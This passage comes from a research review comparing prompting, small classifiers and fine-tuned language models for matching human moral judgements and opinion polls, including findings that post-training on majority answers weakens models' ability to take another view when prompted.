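| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 60.0% |

Phi-4-14B is by far the smallest of the four models, and GPT-5.6-Terra is the newest. The models' answers matched people's most closely when the share was very small or very large, where people also agreed with one another. For shares in between, the models judged fairness more strictly than people did. They also chose more selfishly when they could swap shares, and almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else at their own expense.

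This result conflicts with Takemoto's finding that larger models come closer to human preferences. The tasks may explain the difference. A stronger model can work out precisely whether a share of treasure meets a mathematical standard of fairness, but most people don't do that calculation. In the crash dilemmas, larger models may mainly have learned which common preferences apply. Either way, a developer can't assume that the next release will match the population better.

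In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still listed exaggerated preferences and sensitivity to language, personas and framing among the main findings about models' moral judgements. But they rely mostly on experiments from 2024 and 2025, so this is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. More recent tests still find that models match people's judgements well on clear cases and poorly on divided ones, and that models' reasons differ from people's. The exact sizes of the persona, language and rewording effects are most likely to be out of date.

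### Prompting and training on the same data

The best comparisons give a prompted model and a trained one the same questions and score both against the same people's answers. Only a few studies have done this, and not all of them found that training worked better.

Fine-tuning clearly outperformed the best prompts on Suh and colleagues' opinion polls. It also improved results on the kidney choices, though the comparison there was only with the same models before fine-tuning. Including a person's earlier kidney choices in the prompt gave mixed results.

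On the treasure questions, fine-tuning mostly made Phi-4-14B repeat the most common answer. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on 10 million human responses, matched people's ratings of the edited acts no better than its base model did (0.61 against 0.64). These results suggest that training helps most on new questions that resemble the old ones, and that it hasn't yet made models better at recognizing which small details matter to people.

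*Population Fidelity* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on only German or only Mexican respondents with the released versions of the same models. It tests both on the same groups of people and reports results separately for the target country and for everyone. Other studies could copy this design, which shows whether training on Germans, for example, improves the match with Germans and how it affects the match with everybody else.

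### Training can make prompts less effective

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training a model on majority answers and then prompting it for users who want another view can fail. They used everyday decisions between two options, each expressing one side of a cultural difference, such as putting the individual or the group first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose one side every time, then tested them on new questions.

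Under ordinary fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions very early in training. They also became steadily worse at taking the other side, even when the prompt described it and told them to follow it. This happened on topics that weren't in the training data and, later, in written answers as well as multiple choice. Reward-based training and DPO had similar effects, which were stronger when the developer let the model move further from its original behaviour.

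Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which option expressed the view. In most of the failures, the models could no longer identify it. Models identified the right option but chose the other one in only a small share of the failures. A little extra training on this identification task restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the new default in place.

The experiment was deliberately one-sided, but a developer who keeps only the majority label for each dilemma trains the model in a similar way. A model trained to answer "report the friend" might give the same advice even when the prompt begins "You value loyalty above everything". This is another reason to keep the individual votes and to test prompts again after any fine-tuning.

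### Comparisons across studies

Most other evidence comes from studies with different dilemmas, people and measures. It supports a rough comparison at best.

| | Prompting | Small classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data needed | None to run it, some to test it; value profiles also need people's reasons | Votes on many dilemmas; GroupNet's 480 were probably too few | Thousands of votes, on as many dilemmas as possible |
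| Match to the majority | Good where people largely agree | Good on clear cases | Good on cases like the training data |
| Match to the split | Poor with plain prompts, much better with value profiles in one study | Possible on other tasks, but GroupNet showed little sign of it | Strongest results so far, on opinion polls |
| Response to small edits | Poor in older models | Little evidence on moral dilemmas | No improvement in Centaur |
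| Updating | Edit the prompt | Collect votes and retrain, cheaply | Collect votes, retrain and repeat the safety tests |
| Openness to inspection | Anyone can read the prompt, but not why the model responds as it does | Complete for a decision tree, limited for a text encoder | Limited, though the developer can publish the data and weights |

Error figures from different studies are hard to compare. Value profiles left an average error of 8 points on Reddit verdicts, and fine-tuning left Suh and colleagues' largest model at a distance of 0.094 on poll questions. These figures look similar, but the poll questions often had more than two options, the distance measure accounts for how far apart the options are, and the poll answers came from national samples instead of a forum.

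Prompting also needs more data than it seems to if the developer tries many prompts, because the best prompt's score on the dilemmas used to choose it tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose she tests 20 prompts on 50 dilemmas, each prompt would match the majority 70% of the time in the long run, and their errors are independent. The best of the 20 will score about 82% by luck. Real prompts tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but she should still choose the prompt on one set of dilemmas and score it on another, as she would with a trained model.

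Prompting's clearest advantage is that it is easy to update. If a new survey finds that support for reporting the friend has dropped to 50%, the developer can put the new figure in the prompt the same day. For a dilemma she has already surveyed, supplying the result will usually work better than asking the model to guess. She needs the model's own estimate only for dilemmas nobody has voted on. If a company updates its model without notice, the change can do the most damage on these dilemmas, because she has no votes to check the new answers against.

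None of these studies tests value-profile prompting and a fine-tuned model on the same moral dilemmas, which would be the most useful comparison. The Moral Dilemma Dataset has more than enough votes for it. A fair test would train the model on most of the dilemmas, build the value profiles from the same ones, and score both methods on the rest. It should also include asking a model directly, "Out of 100 people, how many would say this is acceptable?", which needs only one reply per dilemma, while the profiles need dozens.
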